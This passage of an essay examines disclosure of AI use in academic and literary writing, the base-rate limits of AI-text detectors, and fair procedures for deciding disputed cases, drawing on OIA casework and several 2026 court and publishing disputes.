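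SODA already required disclosure. Kretschmer thinks the rule was so vague that authors who broke it were rarely punished and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be useful. That supports a more precise rule, but a longer form is unlikely to stop people who submit papers they haven't read.

Gray has a better argument about everyone else. If every paper must carry a statement, even if only to say that no AI tools were used, then a missing statement stands out. An author who would have stayed silent has to decide whether to lie, and many won't. An editor who later finds undisclosed AI text can also point to a false statement instead of arguing about what the author should have mentioned.

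In mathematics, disclosing AI use also serves to document the method. Huiberts points out in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that mathematicians never needed to describe their methods because they all used the same ones. Now their methods differ, and a sentence naming the model that proved Lemma 1 gives credit without explaining how the work was done. Huiberts wants a full methods section, which could easily fill a page.

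Turner has objections to disclosure rules besides his doubts about where editing ends. He argues that they make only honest authors explain themselves, since a dishonest one can leave the box unticked. He thinks the rules can't be enforced, because a detector can't establish whether someone took an argument from a model and then wrote every sentence alone. He also expects them to seem dated eventually, as a 1990s declaration of spellchecking would now. After reading many of his own students' disclosures, he's increasingly unsure how much he learns from them.

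A detector can't identify borrowed arguments, and it often misses AI wording too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts that various models had rewritten. Pangram labelled 26.5% of the rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human, and the rate depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten them. But it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. Enforcement is therefore possible but patchy. A flag is a good reason to question an author's statement that they used no AI, but a clean result can't confirm it.

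### How readers react

Turner also worries that disclosing AI use makes readers suspicious before they start reading, and that denying it does too. He cites a study in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that when readers learned a writer had used AI, even just for editing, they credited that writer with less ownership of the text than someone who had worked alone.

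Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise a more encouraging experiment with research abstracts. Readers gave the highest marks for clarity to abstracts described as written by a person and edited by AI, and the lowest for quality and trust to those described as entirely AI-written. When there was no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased their trust.

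Readers evidently react to how a writer used AI as well as to whether she used it. A bare "AI was used" is therefore the worst choice for a writer who only had her grammar fixed, since readers may imagine the model did much more. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) likewise advises mathematicians to state precisely what they used the tool for, because this exposes them to less suspicion than a blanket statement.

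Precise disclosure has a drawback for second-language writers. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing a translation can reveal that the author isn't a native speaker, and they suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers. They also mention a benefit of disclosure that Turner leaves out. If a detector later flags the text, an author who has already described the editing is in a much better position than one who mentions it only after being accused.

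On this evidence, requiring writers to disclose their use of AI makes sense where readers would use the information, as a teacher would, and where the rule specifies which uses to report. The requirement does almost nothing to screen out dishonest authors. A journal that only wants someone to take responsibility for the findings may reasonably do without it, as JACC does.

### Four formats

A yes-or-no disclosure of AI use is quick to complete but gives a reader almost no information. *CreditMap*, a system for logging contributions to research done with AI, provides a rough comparison. In a test of 250 questions about who had done what, its full logs led to the right answer 94% of the time, a simple list of roles 68%, and a yes-or-no disclosure never. The zero isn't surprising, because the questions were the kind the logs are designed to answer, and "yes" can't identify who proposed a hypothesis.

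Free text lets a writer describe an unusual process. It also lets her write "to improve readability", or copy what 94 other papers used.

Brewster (2026), in *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, proposes a label from 5 to 0 beside the byline. Brewster, who runs a publishing start-up, defines the levels roughly as follows:

- **5, Human:** no AI except a spellchecker.
- **4, Assisted:** AI helped with research, headlines or grammar but never rewrote a sentence.
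- **3, Polished:** the author wrote a full draft and AI rewrote parts of it.
- **2, Co-written:** both produced paragraphs, but the argument is the author's.
- **1, Ghostwritten:** AI wrote the first draft from the author's notes or reporting.
- **0, AI slop:** AI wrote the text from a prompt, with light edits at most.

A newspaper reader can understand the scale at a glance, and it distinguishes a polished draft from a generated one. But few people will apply a label containing the word "slop" to their own work. Like a single percentage, the scale also combines ideas and words in one number. Its levels mostly reflect the words, although Brewster himself writes that readers want to know about both.

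Asking writers to disclose their AI use task by task separates AI editing from AI authorship. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a template in which authors name the listed tasks they used AI for and the important ones they didn't, explain how they checked the output, and take responsibility for it. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that scored at least 3.5 in the survey, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for the rest.

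The two students from the first section, one typing and one dictating, show how much the choice of format matters.

| Format | Typed essay, model's thesis | Dictated essay |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | AI used | AI used |
| Free text | Up to the student | Up to the student |
| 0-to-5 scale | Probably 4 | Probably 1 |
| List of tasks | AI proposed the thesis and restructured paragraphs | AI wrote the text from instructions |

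For a teacher who is assessing argument, the scale ranks the two students in the wrong order. The task list avoids this problem, but she would need to change which tasks it treats as most important. The computer scientists rated suggesting a paper's structure as one of the least important uses to disclose, but in an essay course, structure may be much of what the student is there to learn.

### Two disclosures for one essay

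Suppose a student writes 1,000 words arguing that the town library should stay open on Sundays. A model gave her one of the arguments and later shortened her draft. She could write:

> I used AI to improve the language and readability of this essay. All ideas are my own, and I take full responsibility for the content.

Or she could write:

> On 2 March I asked ChatGPT how the town could run the library more cheaply. It made five suggestions. I used one, the volunteers in paragraph 4, and wrote that paragraph myself. On 6 March I gave it my full draft of 1,250 words and asked it to correct the grammar and cut the draft to 1,000. It deleted my sentence about falling Sunday visits, which I put back in paragraph 5. I checked the other changes against my draft and accepted them. I used no other AI tools. I have saved my notes, the draft and both chats.

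The short version is false because the volunteers weren't her idea, but she may well believe it. She wrote that paragraph herself, and participants in the memory experiment most often claimed a chatbot's idea as their own when they had put it in their own words. The rest of the statement is too vague to be wrong, since "improve the language" could mean changing three commas or cutting a fifth of the essay.

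A teacher can check nearly every sentence of the long version by opening the chat of 2 March and counting the suggestions, looking for the volunteers in paragraph 4, and comparing the saved draft with the essay. The paragraph numbers serve the same purpose as the numbered lemmas in *mathAIdisclose*, a CTAN package that links each item in a mathematician's disclosure to the result it concerns.

The long version also credits ChatGPT with the idea about the volunteers, even though the student wrote that paragraph and stands behind it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) applies the same principle to proofs, where a key lemma supplied by AI remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the authors check it.

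She should write the statement as she goes along. A line added on 2 March takes a minute and doesn't depend on her memory, and a contribution report from the model can fill in the word counts and the deleted sentence. One claim will remain beyond checking, that she used no other AI tools, since no saved file can prove it. (What drafts and chats can prove is a matter for the next section.)

A statement of eight or nine sentences is reasonable for a teacher but too long for a newspaper. An editor could print "ChatGPT suggested one of the arguments and helped to shorten this column" and keep the full statement on file in case a reader asks which argument it was.

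## Deciding a disputed case

Suppose a detector flags a student's essay, and she says she used AI only to fix the grammar. Her teacher has to work out what she did, whether the course allowed it, and how sure to be before imposing a penalty. An editor with a flagged manuscript has much the same problem, but usually consults a contract instead of a course handbook.

### Why a flag is not a finding

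In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, a model generated 100 and lightly edited 400, and students wrote the other 500 without AI. The flag rates in the table are illustrative, though 30% is close to the average Saha and Feizi found in early 2025 for very lightly polished texts.

| Essays | Number | Flag rate | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by AI | 100 | 95% | 95 | 43% |
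| Lightly edited by AI | 400 | 30% | 120 | 55% |
| Written without AI | 500 | 1% | 5 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 220 | 100% |

The detector catches 95% of the generated essays, but only 43% of the essays it flags are generated. A teacher who accused all 220 students whose essays were flagged of handing in generated work would be wrong about 125 of them. Most of these errors come from edited essays, because edited essays outnumber generated ones four to one.

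If the course bans all AI, 215 of the 220 flagged students (98%) broke the rule, so a flag is almost conclusive. If it allows light editing, only 95 (43%) did, so a flag is more likely wrong than right.

A better detector helps a lot. Suppose it still flags 95% of the generated essays but only 5% of the edited ones and 0.1% of the unaided ones. It would then flag about 116 essays, 82% of them generated. But if only 20 of the 1,000 students had generated their essays, and 580 had written without AI, it would flag about 40 essays, of which 19, or 48%, were generated. Even with a very good detector, the chance that a flagged essay was generated depends on how common cheating is in the class, which teachers rarely know.

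Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the *balance of probabilities*, which American institutions tend to call the *preponderance of the evidence*. Under either name, the panel must think the student more likely than not broke the rule. Flags that are right 43% or 48% of the time don't meet that standard. Flags that are right 82% of the time would, but only if the panel could defend its guess about the rest of the class, and the panel would still wrongly accuse 18 of every 100 flagged students. *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, argues that opaque scores are a poor basis for such a finding, since nobody at the hearing can examine how the software reached them.

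### A fair procedure

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* on AI says that the university has to prove its allegation, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. This matters more for AI than for most kinds of misconduct because, as Chua (2026) points out in *Which Hunt?*, writers can hardly prove they didn't use AI, short of producing handwritten notes from before 2022.

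The procedure below mostly follows the OIA's advice, and editors could use it too.

1. Find the rule that applied when the writer did the work. Check whether it allowed editing, and whether anyone had told the writer about it.
2. Tell the writer in writing which rule and which passages are in question, and share all the evidence, including the detector's report.
3. Collect evidence of more than one kind, such as notes, drafts, chats, references and earlier work. A second detector is more evidence of the same kind, and asking a chatbot whether it wrote the text, as a professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce did, adds nothing.
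4. Hear the writer. Ask how they produced the text as well as what it means, and give them enough notice to prepare.
5. Decide on a standard of proof that the writer knew in advance, and give reasons for both the finding and the penalty.
6. Have somebody else decide any appeal.

The OIA also wants universities to consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could explain the student's style, and whether the student misunderstood which tools the rules allowed. It approves of teaching students instead of punishing them for minor or first offences. That seems especially right for co-written text, because the rules differ so much.

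### The Adelphi essay

Several of these steps went wrong in a dispute over a history essay at Adelphi University in New York. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted the essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using generative AI. Turnitin, a detector many universities use, had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Oelze also wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student", Newsday reports.

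The teacher and student disagree about what Newby said when they met. Oelze reported that Newby denied that AI had fabricated the essay but admitted using Grammarly. Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor, not Grammarly, had helped him with grammar.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer still found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. He added that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default, and encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed to the same officer, who turned him down.

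Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation that everything else depended on. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and the officer hadn't considered the two favourable detector results. The same person made both the original decision and the decision on appeal, so the right of appeal meant little.

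The ruling doesn't decide whether Newby used AI, because New York courts review a private university's discipline only to see whether it had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. The two favourable results weren't strong evidence of innocence, since many detectors miss a good deal of AI text, but an officer's weighing them and finding them weak is quite different from ignoring them.

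Newby's family spent six figures on legal costs to overturn a workshop requirement. They told Newsday that a second accusation could have led to his expulsion.

In October 2026, a student at the University of Houston–Downtown also won an appeal against an F given for allegedly submitting AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). The outcome alone doesn't show that the student didn't use AI, because an appeal can also succeed when the evidence is weak or the procedure unfair.

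### Grammar tools and a late oral exam

Agreeing on an answer to "Did you use Grammarly?" wouldn't have settled much at Adelphi. Grammarly began as a grammar checker and now also rewrites and generates text, so a "yes" could mean anything from a corrected comma to a generated paragraph. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026), the literary agent Kate McKean accepts Grammarly corrections of the kind Microsoft Word makes but advises writers against letting it go further. She wouldn't count even that further use as using AI, though she does count asking a chatbot for feedback.

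One case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) also involved Grammarly. Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a *viva*, an oral examination on the work. The examiners decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough and hadn't shown that it was their own. The university gave it a mark of zero. The student replied that the viva had taken place long after the coursework, and that they had used Grammarly because they believed second-language students were allowed to.

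The OIA upheld the complaint. The university hadn't shared its evidence before the viva. In the viva, it asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked, and it then relied on the viva alone. Its answer to the appeal showed no meaningful consideration of the point about Grammarly. The OIA recommended that the university offer to consider the case afresh, but didn't rule that Grammarly was permitted or that the student had written the work.

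In a second case, the panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript of the viva and found that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google. The panel also hadn't considered any notes, plans or earlier drafts, which the university's own procedure called for. The OIA accepted only one part of the decision, the finding of collusion, because another person had given the student help that went beyond the university's proofreading policy.

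Notes made more difference in the case of a student with autism, who sent a university details of how they had planned an essay. The panel found misconduct without properly considering these notes. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the facts and decided there had been no misconduct, which makes the result much clearer than Newby's.

### Findings that stood

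Universities also win such cases, usually with more evidence than a detector score. One student told the examiners in a viva that they had used AI to help write a dissertation, which they hadn't declared on the submission form. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty or effort. The OIA rejected the complaint because the university had a clear policy, had previously drawn the student's attention to it, and had considered draft notes and written replies as well as the admission.

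Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that a Minnesota court upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a student over alleged AI use in an exam. Faculty had said the answers showed signs of AI, and the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. Under that test, the court considered whether a reasonable panel could have reached the decision, so it didn't decide for itself what the student had done.

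Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. An invented reference is better evidence of AI authorship than a smooth style, because anyone can check whether the source exists, but it isn't conclusive. A postgraduate in England blamed wrong references on poor record-keeping, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university found against the student without explaining why this was unconvincing, but agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns. A university could also charge a student with using false references, since they mislead readers whether a person or a model invented them.

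Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* reports that panels found 12 of the 14 AI allegations in 2024/25 proven and two not proven. Penalties ranged from an informal reprimand to one expulsion. The high rate may mean that Imperial pursues only strong cases or that its panels are easily convinced, but the totals don't show which.

In one OIA case, an MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector, which classified parts of it as AI-generated. The university answered that such tools weren't conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the university could give more weight to the marker's account of the work than to the detector result. Double-marking and an external examiner's report also supported the marker. But a student with a detailed account and supporting notes should be able to make the same argument.

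### Novels without a hearing

A literary agent who has doubts about a novel can drop it without proving anything. McKean says she would reject a manuscript that felt like AI, and that it isn't her job to find out whether AI wrote it. If she suspected an existing client, she would reread the book and talk to the client, without using a detector.

In November 2026, the agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, already had publishing deals. A British publisher had run the manuscript through Pangram, which indicated AI generation. But according to O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, O'Connor Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, and two other detectors had classified portions of the book as human. She admitted using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting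 but denied that a language model had any part in her prose.

O'Keefe wrote that she had stopped representing O'Connor Mertens "out of an abundance of caution" and was suspending all the deals. O'Connor Mertens has since repeated her denial and cited her drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. O'Keefe's letter mentions only a "significant question-mark", so the AI use remains an allegation. Pangram rarely flags human prose, so its result needs an explanation, even with contrary results from two weaker detectors. But one score doesn't establish what, if anything, AI contributed to the book.

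Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal worth over $2 million in the summer of 2026 after an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of his novel (Duke, 2026, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*). Falade said the story and the voice were his own and cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. His agents withdrew the book because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them, and they indicated that his account had changed in some respects (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Guilty Until Proven Human*). A changed account is a reason to ask more questions, but it is weak evidence of lying, because people in the memory experiment often misremembered which ideas were theirs.

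Thélyson Orélien's novel *It Was That or Die* was on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, when critics accused him of using AI, which he denied. Weeks later, his Canadian publisher, Boréal, dropped him because it had found signs of AI use in his early drafts, as Friedman (2026) reports in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Boréal's conclusion goes further than the critics' suspicion, but it is one publisher's judgement and doesn't establish how much of the novel a model wrote.

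Santiago Schnell, the Dartmouth provost, said he had used ChatGPT to check a column's grammar and refine some arguments. A faculty committee formally found that he had used AI to meaningfully alter his writing and hadn't been forthcoming about it. He resigned in October, as Williams (2026) reports in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*. The findings about his text and his candour are separate, because a writer could be guilty of either one alone.

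### Whether drafts prove anything

Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, thinks O'Connor Mertens's eleven drafts prove little. Friedman argues that a writer can give a model all her notes and a failed draft, then spend weeks asking it to repair a plot hole or improve the ending. That takes longer than the single prompt many people imagine. Such a writer will also have plenty of drafts and notes, because good material helps the model produce a better book. Friedman therefore advises writers not to go out of their way to create a trail of evidence.

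Drafts still narrow the possibilities. A complete draft from before a model touched the text rules out the model having written everything from one prompt. Drafts also let an editor trace each flagged passage back through earlier versions. A paragraph that grew over five versions looks different from one that appeared whole in the seventh. Boréal evidently learned something from Orélien's early versions. If traces of AI in a draft make AI use more likely, then a careful search that finds none must make it less likely, at least slightly.

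Convincing drafts make AI authorship less likely, but how much less depends on how often people who use AI can also produce them. In the earlier example, 95 of the 220 flagged essays were generated and 125 were not. The teacher could ask every student for drafts. The percentages here are again illustrative.

| Students who can produce convincing drafts | Generated essays with drafts | Other essays with drafts | Chance that a flagged essay with drafts is generated |
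|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those who generated, 70% of the others | 9.5 | 87.5 | 10% |
| 50% of those who generated, 70% of the others | 47.5 | 87.5 | 35% |

In the first row, the drafts reduce the chance from 43% to 10%, which should end most cases. In the second, they reduce it only to 35%. Friedman in effect places novelists who use AI in the second row, or a worse one. She may be right about them, but a student who generated an essay the night before the deadline probably belongs in the first.

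Missing drafts are weaker evidence than they seem, because some people write in one sitting and save over the same file. In the first row, 37.5 of the 125 students who didn't generate their essays have no convincing drafts, and they make up 30% of all the flagged students without convincing drafts.

Drafts can also be faked. The OIA's *Academic misconduct* (2023) describes a plagiarism case, unrelated to AI, in which a student claimed to have submitted the wrong versions of two essays. Asked for the right ones, the student produced two drafts that contained changes made after the accusation. A dated copy that someone else received at the time, such as one emailed to a tutor, is much harder to alter. It also helps to compare several kinds of record, as the organisers of the Commonwealth prize did before they cleared Jamir Nazir.

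### What process records show

A *process record* is evidence of how somebody made a text. Drafts and notes are the most common kind, and the table covers four others.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | When each passage appeared, and whether it grew or arrived whole | A writer can retype a model's text, and an honest writer may paste in a section drafted elsewhere | Abandoned passages, comments and working hours |
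| Keystroke log | Typing, pauses, deletions and pastes | Copying from another screen is still typing, and dictation may leave hardly any keystrokes | Every deleted sentence, and private messages too if the program records the whole computer |
| Prompts and replies | What the writer asked for, and which ideas the model raised first | The writer can leave out a chat or use another account | Personal matters in the same chat |
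| Oral examination | Whether the writer understands the text and can explain its choices | Memory fades, nerves and language interfere, and a student can study a generated essay | Little data unless someone records it, but considerable stress |

The best record to use depends on the accusation, because each record covers different contributions. Version history is usually the place to start if the rule concerns wording, while the chats matter most if it concerns ideas. For example, the student from the first section typed the essay around a model's thesis, so a keystroke log would show ordinary typing and not where the thesis came from.

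An oral examination is the only one of the four that tests understanding, but a student can understand an essay without having written it. A student who had a model polish her draft should pass easily, but so might one who spent an evening studying a generated essay. Failing is weaker evidence if the examination takes place months later, and the OIA advises examiners to allow for the delay. Some students can't reasonably be expected to attend. The student with autism who was eventually cleared also had anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, and answered in writing instead.

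McKean thinks writers who use a computer needn't create extra records, because time stamps, version history and keyboard logging already give them all the proof they need. Friedman also thinks writers needn't create extra records, but out of doubt that any records would be enough. O'Connor Mertens's experience supports Friedman's prediction about how the industry will react, but it doesn't show that the drafts were worthless as evidence.

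It makes more sense to ask for the history of a disputed file after a specific concern has arisen than to require every student to install a keystroke logger. The logger would be a heavy burden, and a student could get around it by retyping text from a second screen. The writer can open the file's history on their own screen and skip anything unrelated, and anyone who keeps copies should delete them once the time for an appeal has passed. Refusing to hand over a whole chat account shouldn't count as an admission.

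### Writing the decision

Suppose the student with the essay on Sunday library opening handed in the short disclosure, which said that AI had improved her language and that all the ideas were her own. The course allows AI to correct and shorten a draft, but students have to acknowledge any argument that came from a model. A detector flags the essay. She gives her teacher her notes, her draft of 1,250 words and both chats, and explains how she worked. The teacher could write:

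> I asked for your records because of the detector's result, but I have not relied on that result for this decision. Your draft of 6 March contains every argument in the essay and most of its wording. I find that you wrote the essay and that ChatGPT corrected and shortened it, which the course allows. I also find it more likely than not that the argument about volunteers came from ChatGPT, because it first appears in ChatGPT's reply of 2 March and is not in your earlier notes. The course required you to acknowledge this. You told me you had forgotten where the idea came from, and I have no evidence that you meant to mislead me. I am asking you to correct the disclosure, and I will mark the essay without credit for that argument. If you disagree, you can appeal to the head of department.

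The letter states the operation and the idea, as the *Financial Times* did when it said in its note that AI had condensed Hausmann's draft. If the student later finds a February notebook entry about volunteers, she will know which finding to challenge.
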